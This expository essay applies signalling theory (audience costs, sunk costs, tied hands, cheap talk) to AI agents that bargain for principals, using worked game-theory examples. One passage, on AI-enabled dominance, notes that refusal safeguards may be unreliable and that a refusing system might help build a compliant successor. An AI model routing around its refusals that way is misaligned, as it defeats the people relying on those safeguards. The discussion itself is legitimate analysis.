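# Costly Signals, Audience Costs and Tied Hands for AI Agents That Have No Domestic Public

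## Why a threat or promise needs backing, and what a domestic public does for a leader

In international relations, a threat or promise is credible when the state that receives it expects the sender to act on it. Words alone rarely create that expectation, so scholars have concentrated on what can back them: money spent in advance, positions from which retreat is difficult, and citizens who would punish a leader for bluffing. The penalty that a public imposes on a leader who makes a threat and then backs down is called an audience cost. The theory was developed to explain governments, but AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or firm by sending messages, placing orders and so on) face the same difficulty when they bargain with one another, and they have no citizens to punish them for bluffing.

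### A warning in 1950

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea toward the Yalu River, the border with China. The Chinese government tried to warn Washington that it would fight rather than let the Americans occupy all of the North. The advance continued, and Chinese troops then entered the war secretly and suddenly, against an army that had left itself badly exposed. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling treated the episode as a failure of communication. He could not tell whether American officials had missed, misunderstood or disbelieved the warning, and he acknowledged that the Chinese may have done their best to make it convincing.

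Disbelief, if that was the cause, would have been reasonable. China's leaders knew how much they would bear to keep a hostile army away from their border, and the Americans did not. Game theorists call such a hidden characteristic the sender's type. In a crisis, the one that matters is usually resolve, the willingness to fight or bear costs rather than give way. According to Powell (2006), an informational problem arises when the parties have private information, for instance about their military capabilities or what they would gain by winning, and have reasons to misrepresent it. Both conditions held in 1950. China had good reason to say it would fight whether or not it was ready to, because the warning was easy to give and might have stopped the advance.

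Suppose American officials thought there was one chance in four that China would fight. If China would issue the same warning whether or not it was resolved to fight, hearing it would leave their estimate at one in four. Now suppose an unresolved China would issue the warning only half the time. Out of eight cases, China would be resolved in two and warn in both, and unresolved in six and warn in three. Two of the five warnings would come from a resolved China, so hearing one would raise the estimate to two in five. The less likely an unresolved China is to issue the warning, the more the warning raises the estimate.

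James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* starts from the puzzle that wars recur even though they are costly. Because fighting costs both sides something, he argues, there will under very broad conditions be a settlement that both would prefer to war. In Korea, it might have been a halt some distance south of the Yalu. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments can miss such a settlement. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping the bargain afterwards. Powell describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a state that offers more is more likely to avert war but keeps less for itself.

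### Chicken and the steering wheel

Schelling's answer was that a party can sometimes stop arguing about its intentions and change them, where the other side can see. The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the nuclear diplomacy of the 1950s to this pastime, in which two drivers race toward each other along the white line of a straight road and the first to swerve loses. With invented numbers, and driver A's result first in each cell, the game looks like this:

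| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A is certain to go straight, B does better to swerve, and vice versa, so the game has two stable outcomes and each driver prefers a different one. On these numbers, B will keep going as long as he thinks the chance that A holds course is below one in ten. A would like to raise that estimate, but saying "I will not swerve" does little to convince B because every driver says it. In the popular version, which a web post titled *nash equilibrium* (2016) retells in connection with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, A rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. B then no longer has to guess whether A will swerve, and he loses 1 if he swerves and 10 if he keeps going.

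Schelling (1980), the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a simpler example of a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. His general point is that the committed party leaves the other with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. The tactic fails if B does not see it, and fails worse if B has just thrown out his own wheel. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a binding final offer by signing it. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then neither can back down.

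A signal is an action or statement from which others infer something that the sender knows and they do not. A commitment is a step that changes what the sender will later want or be able to do. A driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken has made a commitment, because he can no longer swerve, but this doesn't show whether he is timid or reckless. Schelling also gives an example of a signal. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. His eyes are evidence about him, but they don't commit him to carrying out the threat.

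Diplomatic acts often both signal a commitment and strengthen it. In 1955 the United States Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling thought the resolution mainly enlarged the American obligation, more than it announced an existing one. By declaring the obligation publicly and with ceremony, the government put its prestige at stake, which gave it a new reason to fight.

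### Sunk costs, tied hands, audience costs and cheap talk

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) set out the logic of binding oneself. Around 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis made signalling a subject of its own in the study of foreign policy. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence distinguished costs that a seller bears whatever the buyer does from terms that depend on what the buyer later discovers. Fearon adapted this distinction to states in the 1990s.

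Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separates sinking costs from tying hands. A **sunk cost** is one that the sender pays when it sends the signal, whatever happens later. A house buyer who pays for a structural survey before making an offer has sunk a cost. He loses the fee whether or not he buys, and it doesn't change what the house is worth to him, but someone who was only looking would not have paid it. Fearon's diplomatic example is mobilising troops, which costs money at the outset. But Branislav Slantchev, who studies military coercion, argues that military moves also tie hands, and that theorists who counted only the money were wrong to dismiss mobilisation as a signal.

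**Tied hands** means a cost that falls on the sender only if it fails to do what it said. Schelling's buyer now wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and he wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so will not persuade the seller, so he makes an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Without the bet, buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 ahead. With it, he would be $4,000 behind, and he would lose money at any price above $16,000. A $3,000 forfeit would be too small, because he would still gain at any price below $17,000, and a seller who knew the figures would ask for nearly that.

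Schelling also saw that the seller could get the bet cancelled. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to accept $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A penalty that one person can waive is open to renegotiation. Bets with a great many people would be harder to cancel, because negotiating with all of them would be impractical.

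Schelling discussed a diplomatic counterpart at length, the garrison in West Berlin. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes how the United States had taken on security commitments around the world after 1945 and needed its threats to defend them to be believable. The garrison's roughly 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 with the other Allied troops, could not have held Berlin against the Red Army. Schelling wrote bluntly that what they could do was die, in a way that made it impossible for Washington to let the matter drop. The commitment worked where it was precise, but the obligation to the city as a whole was less so, and the Western governments interpreted it leniently when the Berlin Wall went up.

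An **audience cost** is a tied-hands cost imposed by an audience that punishes the sender for backing down. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may persuade their members beforehand that the firm can pay $2 and that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. They can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. Heads of government do something similar when they make public demands before a conference and stir up public opinion that will treat every concession as appeasement. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a contest in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Staying in the contest is therefore evidence that a leader is willing to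 fight, since a leader who was not would be increasing a penalty he expected to suffer.

A public can back a leader's threat or promise for reasons already seen in the house buyer's bet. It is numerous, so the adversary cannot easily buy its consent to a retreat, and the leader cannot exempt himself from its judgment. Schelling noted that the device works only if both the opening demand and the final outcome become known, and that a negotiator without a public will try to shut out the other side's public by insisting on secrecy. Whether voters punish a bluff is a separate and contested question.

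**Cheap talk** covers messages that cost nothing, bind no one and cannot be checked when sent. An estate agent's remark that another couple is coming to see the house this afternoon is an example. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's outburst to the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 was more or less cheap talk too. If the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, he said, they would burn, and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time. Cheap talk can still convey information. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), Robert Trager traces the formal study of it to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that messages can be more precise the more closely the interests of sender and receiver are aligned.

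### Two purchasing agents

Suppose two hospitals can save $100,000 in total by ordering surgical gloves together, and each has an AI purchasing agent negotiate how to split the saving. The first hospital's agent writes that it will walk away unless its hospital gets $70,000.

That threat involves four parties. The principal is the hospital, the organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is a procurement firm that runs the agent and controls its settings, including its instructions and spending limits. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The counterparty is the second hospital's agent, which has to decide whether to believe the threat.

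The counterparty is in the position of the Americans in 1950. The first hospital may have a private offer from another distributor that would save it $60,000, in which case its agent should refuse an even split, or it may have no other offer and would gain from any share. An agent trying to get a good price would send the same message in both cases, so the counterparty should learn little from the message alone.

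Promises also need backing. If the supplier pays the whole rebate to the second hospital, whose agent has promised to pass on the first hospital's share, that agent may be tempted to keep the share once the money arrives. A signed contract and a court can deal with that. Schelling observed that the ancients exchanged hostages when they had neither. A court can't back a threat to walk away, because nobody can sue an agent for failing to carry it out.

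If the counterparty holds out for an even split, the bluff fails, and the first agent, which has no other offer, accepts $50,000. A prime minister who backed down in public might be removed from office by the people who saw the threat. The agent has no such public. Its principal is $50,000 better off than if the agent had carried out the threat, and so has good reason to be pleased. The counterparty can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

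Schelling described a human purchasing agent who could make such a threat credible. The board of directors has authorized him to pay no more than $16,000, the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows both facts. An AI agent can have a spending limit too, but its operator may be able to raise the limit in a minute, and the counterparty normally cannot see the settings.

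AI agents have no domestic public, which leaves a gap in the theory. Does a threat need an audience, or only a cost that the sender cannot cancel? Do voters actually impose that cost on leaders, or have theorists overestimated their vigilance? Could an AI agent's principal, operator or developer take the public's place? Would it be better to use a log of the agent's statements that outsiders can read and nobody can secretly alter, or a deposit that a third party holds and the agent forfeits if it breaks its word? How much can agents learn from each other through talk that costs nothing? When language models make threats and promises, in experiments or in actual use, do they keep them, and do their counterparties believe them?

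## Models of sunk costs and tied hands

The formal models subtract an audience cost from the sender's payoff, and the equations are the same whether voters, a court or a bank imposes it. The models are therefore relevant to whether AI agents need an audience at all. They also show how large the cost must be before a threat becomes believable.

### A public crisis that grows harder to leave

In Fearon's 1994 model, two leaders compete for one prize. Each knows how bad war would be for himself but not for the other. Suppose that war would mean a loss of 8 for one of them, and that his penalty for backing down starts at zero and rises by 1 a day. Before the eighth day he would rather back down than fight. After it he would rather fight, because the penalty is now larger than the loss from war. A leader who dreads war therefore has reason to back down early, before he is committed to fighting.

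The model also predicts that the side whose penalty for backing down rises more slowly is more likely to back down. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each leader, and A's penalty rises by 1 a day while B's rises by 0.5. Some leaders on both sides are bluffing, and stay in only because they hope the other will give way first. At the start, waiting another day adds 1 to A's penalty, so a bluffing A will wait only if there is at least one chance in ten that B gives way that day. A bluffing B needs only one chance in twenty. In equilibrium, each side gives way just often enough to keep the other's bluffers willing to wait, so at the start B gives way at twice the rate A does.

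In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour, bluffers must do equally well by waiting or quitting. If waiting were better, none would quit. If quitting were better, all would quit at once, and a bluffer who held out one day longer would win the prize. To keep A's bluffers in this balance, B's side has to back down at a rate of about 10% a day. A's side has to back down at only about 5% a day to do the same for B's bluffers, so the leader with the stronger public backs down less often.

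Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, relative audience costs determine which side is more likely to retreat, and each side's observable military strength and interests have no direct effect. He also inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, which might ease mutual fear among democracies. Both conclusions depend on a public that punishes retreat.

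### One signal, sent once

Fearon's 1997 paper replaces the drawn-out contest with a single signal, which makes it easier to compare a sunk cost with tied hands. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, lay out a version of the game in which the moves run as follows:

1. A defender holds a disputed object and learns how much the object is worth to it.
2. The defender chooses a signal. In one version it spends money. In the other it creates a penalty that it will pay only if a challenger attacks and it then gives way.
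3. The challenger, who doesn't know the defender's type, sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or gives way.

The model assumes that the object changes hands whole or not at all, that everyone reads the signal correctly, and that the two sides meet only once. A defender is resolved if it would fight when attacked and unresolved if it would give way.

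With invented numbers, the defender's payoffs are these:

| | Resolved defender | Unresolved defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the object without a fight** | 10 | 4 |
| **Fights** | +1 | −8 |
| **Gives way** | 0 | 0 |

The object's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If there is a war, the challenger has an even chance of winning, and fighting reduces its payoff by 3. A challenger certain of a fight will therefore attack only if half the object's value is more than 3, which means a value above 6. Nothing the defender can say will deter the 40% of challengers who value the object that highly. The other 60% stay away if they are sure the defender will fight and attack if they are sure it will give way.

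In the sunk-cost case, a resolved defender that convinced every challenger would keep the object six times in ten and fight four times in ten, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. An unresolved defender that sent the same signal would keep the object six times in ten and otherwise give way, for an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Without the signal, every challenger would attack it and it would get 0, so it will pay at most 2.4 to copy the signal. If the resolved defender burns 2.4, meaning that it spends the money on something of no other use, the unresolved one gains nothing by doing the same. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals and so reveal their type. The resolved defender ends up with 6.4 − 2.4 = 4.0, compared with 1 if it had sent no signal and fought every challenger.

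An audience cost separates the two types with less loss to the resolved defender. An unresolved defender that copies the threat incurs the penalty only when the challenger attacks, which happens in four cases out of ten. Copying is therefore worth 2.4 − 0.4 × the penalty, which falls to zero when the penalty is 6. The resolved defender makes the same threat but never incurs the penalty, because it fights whenever a challenger attacks, so it keeps the whole 6.4.

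The penalty has to be larger than the sunk cost because the bluffer incurs it only some of the time. If *q* is the share of challengers that a certain fight would deter and *v* is what the object is worth to an unresolved defender, the sunk cost must be *qv* and the penalty must be *qv* / (1 − *q*). The penalty grows quickly as *q* rises. If 90% of challengers were deterrable, a sunk cost of 3.6 would be enough, but the formula gives a penalty of 36. The defender would not need a penalty that large, though, because an unresolved defender would rather fight than incur one above 8.

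Without either kind of cost, a type that would not fight loses nothing by copying the threat of one that would. Both types therefore say they will fight, and the challenger's estimate does not change.

Fearon found that leaders never bluff in the equilibria of either game. No leader burns resources or risks a penalty to send a signal and then gives way when challenged. This is because a bluff gives resolved defenders a motive to send a stronger signal. Suppose half of all defenders are resolved, and both types burn 0.5. Challengers learn nothing from the signal, so they see an even chance of a fight and attack if they value the object at more than 2. Only 20% stay away. The resolved defender gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.3, and the unresolved one gets 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

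Now one defender burns 2.4 instead. An unresolved defender would not do this, because even if every challenger believed the signal, it would end up with 0 instead of 0.3. Challengers should therefore conclude that this defender is resolved, which raises its payoff from 2.3 to 4.0. Every resolved defender has the same reason to burn more, and the unresolved ones drop out. In the 1994 contest, bluffing survives because the penalty starts at zero, so a leader can escalate for a while and then quit with little penalty.

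Besides deterring bluffs, an audience cost can make an unresolved defender willing to carry out its threat. Suppose that this defender loses only 3 by fighting instead of 8. With any audience cost above 3, it then loses less by fighting than by backing down after a threat. Its threat deters six challengers in ten and leads to war with the other four, so the expected payoff is 2.4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is better than giving up the object. Both types therefore make the threat and carry it out. If half of defenders are resolved, the chance of war is 40%, compared with 20% under the sunk cost, where the unresolved half would give way. The defender's average payoff before it learns its type rises from 2.0 under the sunk cost to 3.8.

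Fearon reported this tradeoff, in which leaders do better on average by tying their hands even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. In the example, the extra risk comes entirely from lock-in. When fighting cost the unresolved defender 8 and the penalty was 6, war was as likely as with the sunk cost.

### Penalties too small to stop a bluff

Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do bluff, and that he could not say why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not rule it out in every actual case. One explanation, from Sawada and colleagues, is that the penalties leaders can create may be too small. They cite historical and experimental studies that have found little sign of large penalties.

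In the example, a penalty below 6 is too small to stop the unresolved defender from bluffing. At a penalty of 3, it bluffs one time in five, which leaves it as well off as staying silent. If it always bluffed, challengers would attack so often that it would do better to stay silent. If it never bluffed, challengers would believe the threat, and it would gain by bluffing. With bluffs this frequent, challengers who hear the threat are only five-sixths sure of a fight, and 43% of them stay away, compared with 60% when only resolved defenders make the threat.

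A penalty of 0.5 is so small that the unresolved defender always makes the threat. Challengers therefore learn nothing from the threat, and the penalty only lowers the unresolved defender's payoff when it gives way.

If half of all defenders are resolved, the results are these:

| What the defender does | Resolved defender gets | Unresolved defender gets | Average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
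| **Makes a free statement** | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 40% |
| **Risks a penalty of 0.5** | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 40% |
| **Risks a penalty of 3** | 4.9 | 0 | 2.4 | 29% |
| **Risks a penalty of 6** | 6.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 20% |
| **Burns 2.4** | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |

A small penalty is worse for the defender than none at all. Sawada and colleagues prove more generally that a defender can be worse off when it becomes able to create a larger audience cost. They also show when burning money is better than a penalty. In this example, the penalty is always better if the largest one available is above 2. Below 2, burning money is better if resolved defenders are rare enough, because the bluffs that end in retreat are then frequent and the defender seldom has to burn anything.

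Small penalties also cause wars that a clear signal would have prevented. A challenger that would not attack a defender it knew to be resolved attacks because the defender might be bluffing. Penalties that are too large also raise the risk of war, because unresolved defenders fight to avoid them.

An AI agent may usually face only a weak penalty if its principal, like the first hospital, has no reason to punish a failed bluff. In this model, a slight penalty could leave the principal worse off than no penalty.

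### A signalling rule fixed in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose a different use of commitment. Before the defender knows how resolved it will be, it binds itself to a rule that sets which signal it will send in each case, and the challenger sees the rule. The commitment covers only the signal, so the defender can still give way when a challenger attacks.

A signal normally has to be costly because the unresolved defender could otherwise copy it. A binding rule prevents copying, so the signals only have to look different. If the smallest expense a challenger can see is 0.1, the rule might require a resolved defender to burn 0.1 and an unresolved one to burn nothing. The resolved defender then gets 6.3 instead of 4.0, and the chance of war stays at 20%. Averaged over the two types, the defender gets 3.15, which is nearly as much as the 3.2 it gets with an audience cost of 6 and well above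 what it gets with the smaller penalties. Sawada and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of types, a large enough audience cost beats the rule, and the rule beats every audience cost too small to stop bluffing.

The cheapest rule can also reverse the meaning of the signal, so that burning money shows a lack of resolve. If 80% of defenders are resolved and each of them burns 0.1, the average expense is 0.08. If only the unresolved defenders burn 0.1, the average expense is 0.02. A defender choosing a rule before it knows its type therefore prefers the second. Once it learned that it was unresolved, it would rather skip the payment, but the rule prevents this. The reversed rule has the lower average expense whenever more than half of defenders are resolved.

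Sawada and colleagues suggest that a law or an automated system could hold a state to such a rule. The American DEFCON system already ties levels of threat to visible and costly steps. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces lowered their alert level. He also wanted bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. An algorithm could go further by assessing the state's resolve and carrying out the costly step itself, for instance by expending ammunition where it would hurt nobody. Sawada and colleagues see no comparable way to commit to a rule about audience costs, since a law would have to compel the government to make certain public statements and no others.

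The proposal has two requirements that a real sender may not be able to meet. First, the challenger must believe that nobody will override the rule. Sawada and colleagues leave for later work the case in which the defender can alter its plan or interfere with the algorithm. Second, the rule must be based on a correct measure of the defender's resolve. If officials supply that measure, an unresolved government can report that it is resolved, and the challenger must then decide whether to believe the report.

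An AI agent can follow a signalling rule more faithfully than a ministry can, but its operator could change that rule as quickly and privately as they could change a spending limit.

### Four kinds of cost, and moves that combine them

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two distinctions give four combinations, of which international relations theorists had named only two.

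| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does | The cost depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which save lives and money if war comes |
| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost: running the base for years afterwards | Tied-hands cost: a penalty for backing down |

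An **installment cost** is a future cost that the sender will pay whatever it does. Quek puts the specialised facilities for storing American nuclear weapons at European airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that one base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The government also bears the risk of an accident for as long as the weapons are there. A receiver who counts only the construction cost therefore misses most of the sender's cost.

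An installment cost is weaker than a sunk cost in that the sender may stop bearing it. Quek distinguishes commitments that cost more to dismantle than to maintain from those the sender could abandon. The second kind may need a penalty for abandonment, so an installment cost sometimes works only when combined with tied hands.

A **reducible cost** is one that the sender bears at the start and partly recovers if it keeps its word. Suppose the defender in the example spends 2.4 on shelters, which reduce its losses by 2 if it fights. An unresolved defender would give way and recover nothing, so copying the signal is still not worthwhile. The resolved defender recovers 2 in the four cases out of ten when it fights and ends up with 4.8, compared with 4.0 after a plain sunk cost and 6.4 with tied hands. Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with people.

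Few real signals belong to only one cell of the table. Mobilisation, for example, both sinks costs and ties hands. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that governments mobilise mainly to improve their chances of winning, and that a better chance of winning makes war more attractive relative to backing down.

In his model one state holds a territory and decides how much to mobilise. A rival that wants the territory sees this and either accepts the situation or mobilises too. If the rival mobilises, the first state can give up, strike first or stand firm. If it stands firm, the rival either attacks or gives up. Neither side recovers what it spends on mobilising. If neither gains from striking first, each side's chance of victory equals its share of the total mobilised forces.

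Suppose the rival values the territory at 50, war would cost it another 30 on top of what it spends on troops, and the first state has mobilised 10. If the rival also mobilises 10, it has an even chance of winning, so attacking is worth 25 − 30 = −5 and it will give up if the first state stands firm. If it mobilises 30, its chance of winning is three in four, so attacking is worth 37.5 − 30 = 7.5 and it will attack. The 30 it spent on troops is gone either way, so it doesn't affect this choice. By mobilising more, the rival has tied its own hands without the involvement of any public.

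When one move both sinks costs and ties hands, some results from the simpler models change. Slantchev finds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium, which is a second possible answer to Fearon's puzzle. Peace may require more mobilisation than war does. A state can also mobilise enough to commit itself but too little to undo its opponent's commitment, and both may then prefer war to giving up. Purely military steps can create commitments, which weakens the argument that democracies have a special advantage in signalling.

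The first hospital's agent in the glove negotiation could similarly pay another distributor a non-refundable fee for the right to buy gloves at a price that would save the hospital $60,000. The fee would be a sunk cost, and the right to buy would give the hospital a reason to refuse $50,000, so its threat to walk away would be true. The counterparty would need to see the contract, but nobody would have to punish the agent for bluffing.

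### Promises of restraint

The costs that make a threat believable do not always do the same for a promise to leave the other side alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Quek's four kinds of cost to a promise of this kind that the United States might one day want to make. If American AI development seemed likely to produce a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to prevail in every field of power, a rival that feared for its survival might attack first. The United States would want to assure the rival that it would not use such an advantage to threaten the rival's existence. Patell and Guest stress that the advantage may be technically impossible, but they argue that a rival's fear of it could still be dangerous.

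In their model, the rising state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the rising state obtains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 5 in a preventive war, dominance would be worth 20 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 50 if dominated.

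Sunk costs fail here because the aggressive state gains more from being believed than the restrained one. A restrained state that convinces its rival avoids a war, so it would pay up to 5 for the signal. An aggressive state avoids the same war and then gains 20 from dominance, so it would pay up to 25. The aggressive state would therefore pay for any signal that the restrained state would. In the earlier example, by contrast, being believed was worth 5.4 to the resolved defender (6.4 against the 1 it would have got from fighting every challenger) and only 2.4 to the unresolved one, so a cost between the two could separate them. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since an aggressive state that expects to win dominance will accept the later costs.

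Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 20. An aggressive state then does better by keeping its word, so the rival has no reason to attack. Both types make the promise, so it does not reveal the state's type. It works by changing what an aggressive state will later want to do, so it is more a commitment than a signal. In the basic model, no penalty leads the aggressive state to reveal itself, because doing so would bring on the war. A reducible cost works on the same condition, that the state stands to lose at least as much as it would gain from dominance. Patell and Guest suggest that the state put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise.

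An ordinary audience probably would not impose a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. Other governments punish broken promises by withholding later cooperation, but a state that had achieved dominance might not need their cooperation. Breaking the promise would still do some damage to its reputation, but they think this would probably be too small a penalty on its own.

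This is the **power shift** problem, in which the sender grows until the penalty no longer deters it. A penalty of 25 would keep the state to its promise today, when dominance is worth 20. If powerful AI made the state so rich that losing the same assets hurt it only as much as losing 15 does now, the promise would fail when the rival most needed it. Patell and Guest suggest, tentatively, that the escrow could hold things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or that the state could keep adding to it as its economy grew. A dominant state might also take the assets back by force, unless whoever held them could destroy them first.

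The **type shift** problem is that the sender's aims may change after it has made the promise. The standard models give each state a fixed type, but governments change, and the people in them can change their minds, perhaps most of all when they are close to gaining great power. If *p* is the chance that a restrained state will become aggressive, the rival in the example expects to lose 50*p* by waiting and 5 by attacking, so it will wait only if *p* is 10% or less. In general, the rival will wait only if *p* is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated.

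That calculation assumes that a state that turned aggressive would break its promise, but it would keep the promise if the penalty were above 20. A change of type therefore defeats a tied-hands promise only if the penalty was too small to begin with, or if the new leaders value dominance more than was assumed when the penalty was set. Signals that only reveal the sender's present aims do not protect against a change of type in this way.

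The distinction matters for AI agents because their aims can change faster than a government's. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch its underlying model after the agent makes a promise but before it has to keep it. Evidence about the agent's character when it made the promise may then be a poor guide to what it will do, but a deposit large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating would still be a reason to keep the promise.

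Patell and Guest think restraint would be easier to demonstrate if the rival were less certain of the danger. If the rival thought the United States had only an even chance of ever gaining such an advantage, it could tolerate a 20% risk of aggression instead of 10%. Regular diplomatic contact could also help with type shift, because each meeting gives new evidence of whether the other government's aims have changed.

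The most complete answer to both problems would be to make the forbidden act impossible, so that neither the size of the penalty nor the sender's wishes would matter. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would be AI systems that refuse to help anyone dominate another country, even when the operator asks. They doubt that developers can yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also have to confirm that the systems it knew about behaved as claimed, and that no others existed in secret data centres. A system that refused such requests might still help to build a successor that complied with them.

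## Models of talk that costs nothing

Sunk costs and tied hands deter bluffing by leaving the bluffer worse off, which cheap talk does not do. People still learn a great deal from one another by talking. Game theorists have found that whether talk is informative depends mainly on how far the sender wants the receiver to know the truth.

### Messages that everyone ignores

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a company, Rayco, that has to put a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. One job suits people of high ability and the other suits people of low ability. Sally knows her own ability, and Rayco thinks the chances are even. With Sally's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

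| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **Sally has high ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sally has low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie. In one equilibrium she states her ability and Rayco acts on what she says.

In another equilibrium, Rayco ignores Sally and gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice when high and low ability are equally likely. Because Rayco ignores her, Sally has no reason to make her words depend on her ability, and because they don't, Rayco loses nothing by ignoring her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that one exists in every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium, even when the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing.

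Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in Sally's case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rayco could ignore "my ability is high" only by refusing to understand plain English. Two AI agents that negotiate in English also share a language, so the harder question for them is whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

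Suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally would get 2 from it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability even if her ability were low, so Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. In general, according to Sobel's survey, cheap talk can inform the receiver only if different types of sender want the receiver to do different things. The first hospital's agent in the glove negotiation wants a larger share whether or not it has another offer, so its threat to walk away fails this condition.

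The agent might still convey something by comparing two issues. Sobel describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender cannot credibly say how much it wants either of two things but can credibly say which it wants more. If the agent says that early delivery matters more to its hospital than price, it can expect to do worse on price, so it has less reason to lie.

### How much survives when interests partly diverge

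Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cases between Sally's two. In their model, a sender knows a number and a receiver chooses an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which band the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, and the theorem stands.

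In the standard case, the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. The receiver's ideal is the number itself, and the sender's is 1/20 higher in this example. In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) derives the bands for any gap between the two ideals.

For example, suppose a hospital's wards will need between 0 and 150,000 pairs of gloves next month. The wards' AI agent knows the exact number, and a purchasing agent decides how many to order. The purchasing agent wants to order exactly what the wards will use, while the wards' agent wants 7,500 more, which is 1/20 of the range.

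The purchasing agent can't rely on an exact figure. If it took the figure at face value, the wards' agent would add 7,500. If it knocked 7,500 off, the wards' agent would add 15,000. Farrell and Rabin point out that this reasoning assumes that the messages are precise. If the purchasing agent recognises only three messages, the smallest possible exaggeration may be too large to be tempting:

| Pairs needed | Share of the range | Message | Order |
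|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 0 to 2/15 | "few" | 10,000 |
| 20,000 to 70,000 | 2/15 to 7/15 | "some" | 45,000 |
| 70,000 to 150,000 | 7/15 to 1 | "many" | 110,000 |

The purchasing agent orders the midpoint of the reported band as its best guess, which is 10,000 pairs for "few" and 45,000 for "some". If the wards need 15,000, their agent would like 22,500. It says "few" because that order is 12,500 too small, while the order for "some" would be 22,500 too large. If the wards need 25,000, their agent would like 32,500, and "some" gives the closer order. At the cut-off of 20,000, both messages miss its preferred order by 17,500.

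At every cut-off, the sender's ideal has to lie midway between the two orders, so each band must be wider than the one below it by four times the divergence, or 30,000 pairs. Three bands of 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 fill the range of 150,000 exactly. Four bands cannot fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would need 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000, a total of 180,000.

The same arithmetic gives the largest possible number of messages for other divergences:

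| Divergence as a share of the range | Divergence in pairs of gloves | Most messages possible |
|---|---|---|
| **1/4 or more** | 37,500 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |
| **1/12 to 1/4** | 12,500 to 37,500 | 2 |
| **1/24 to 1/12** | 6,250 to 12,500 | 3 |
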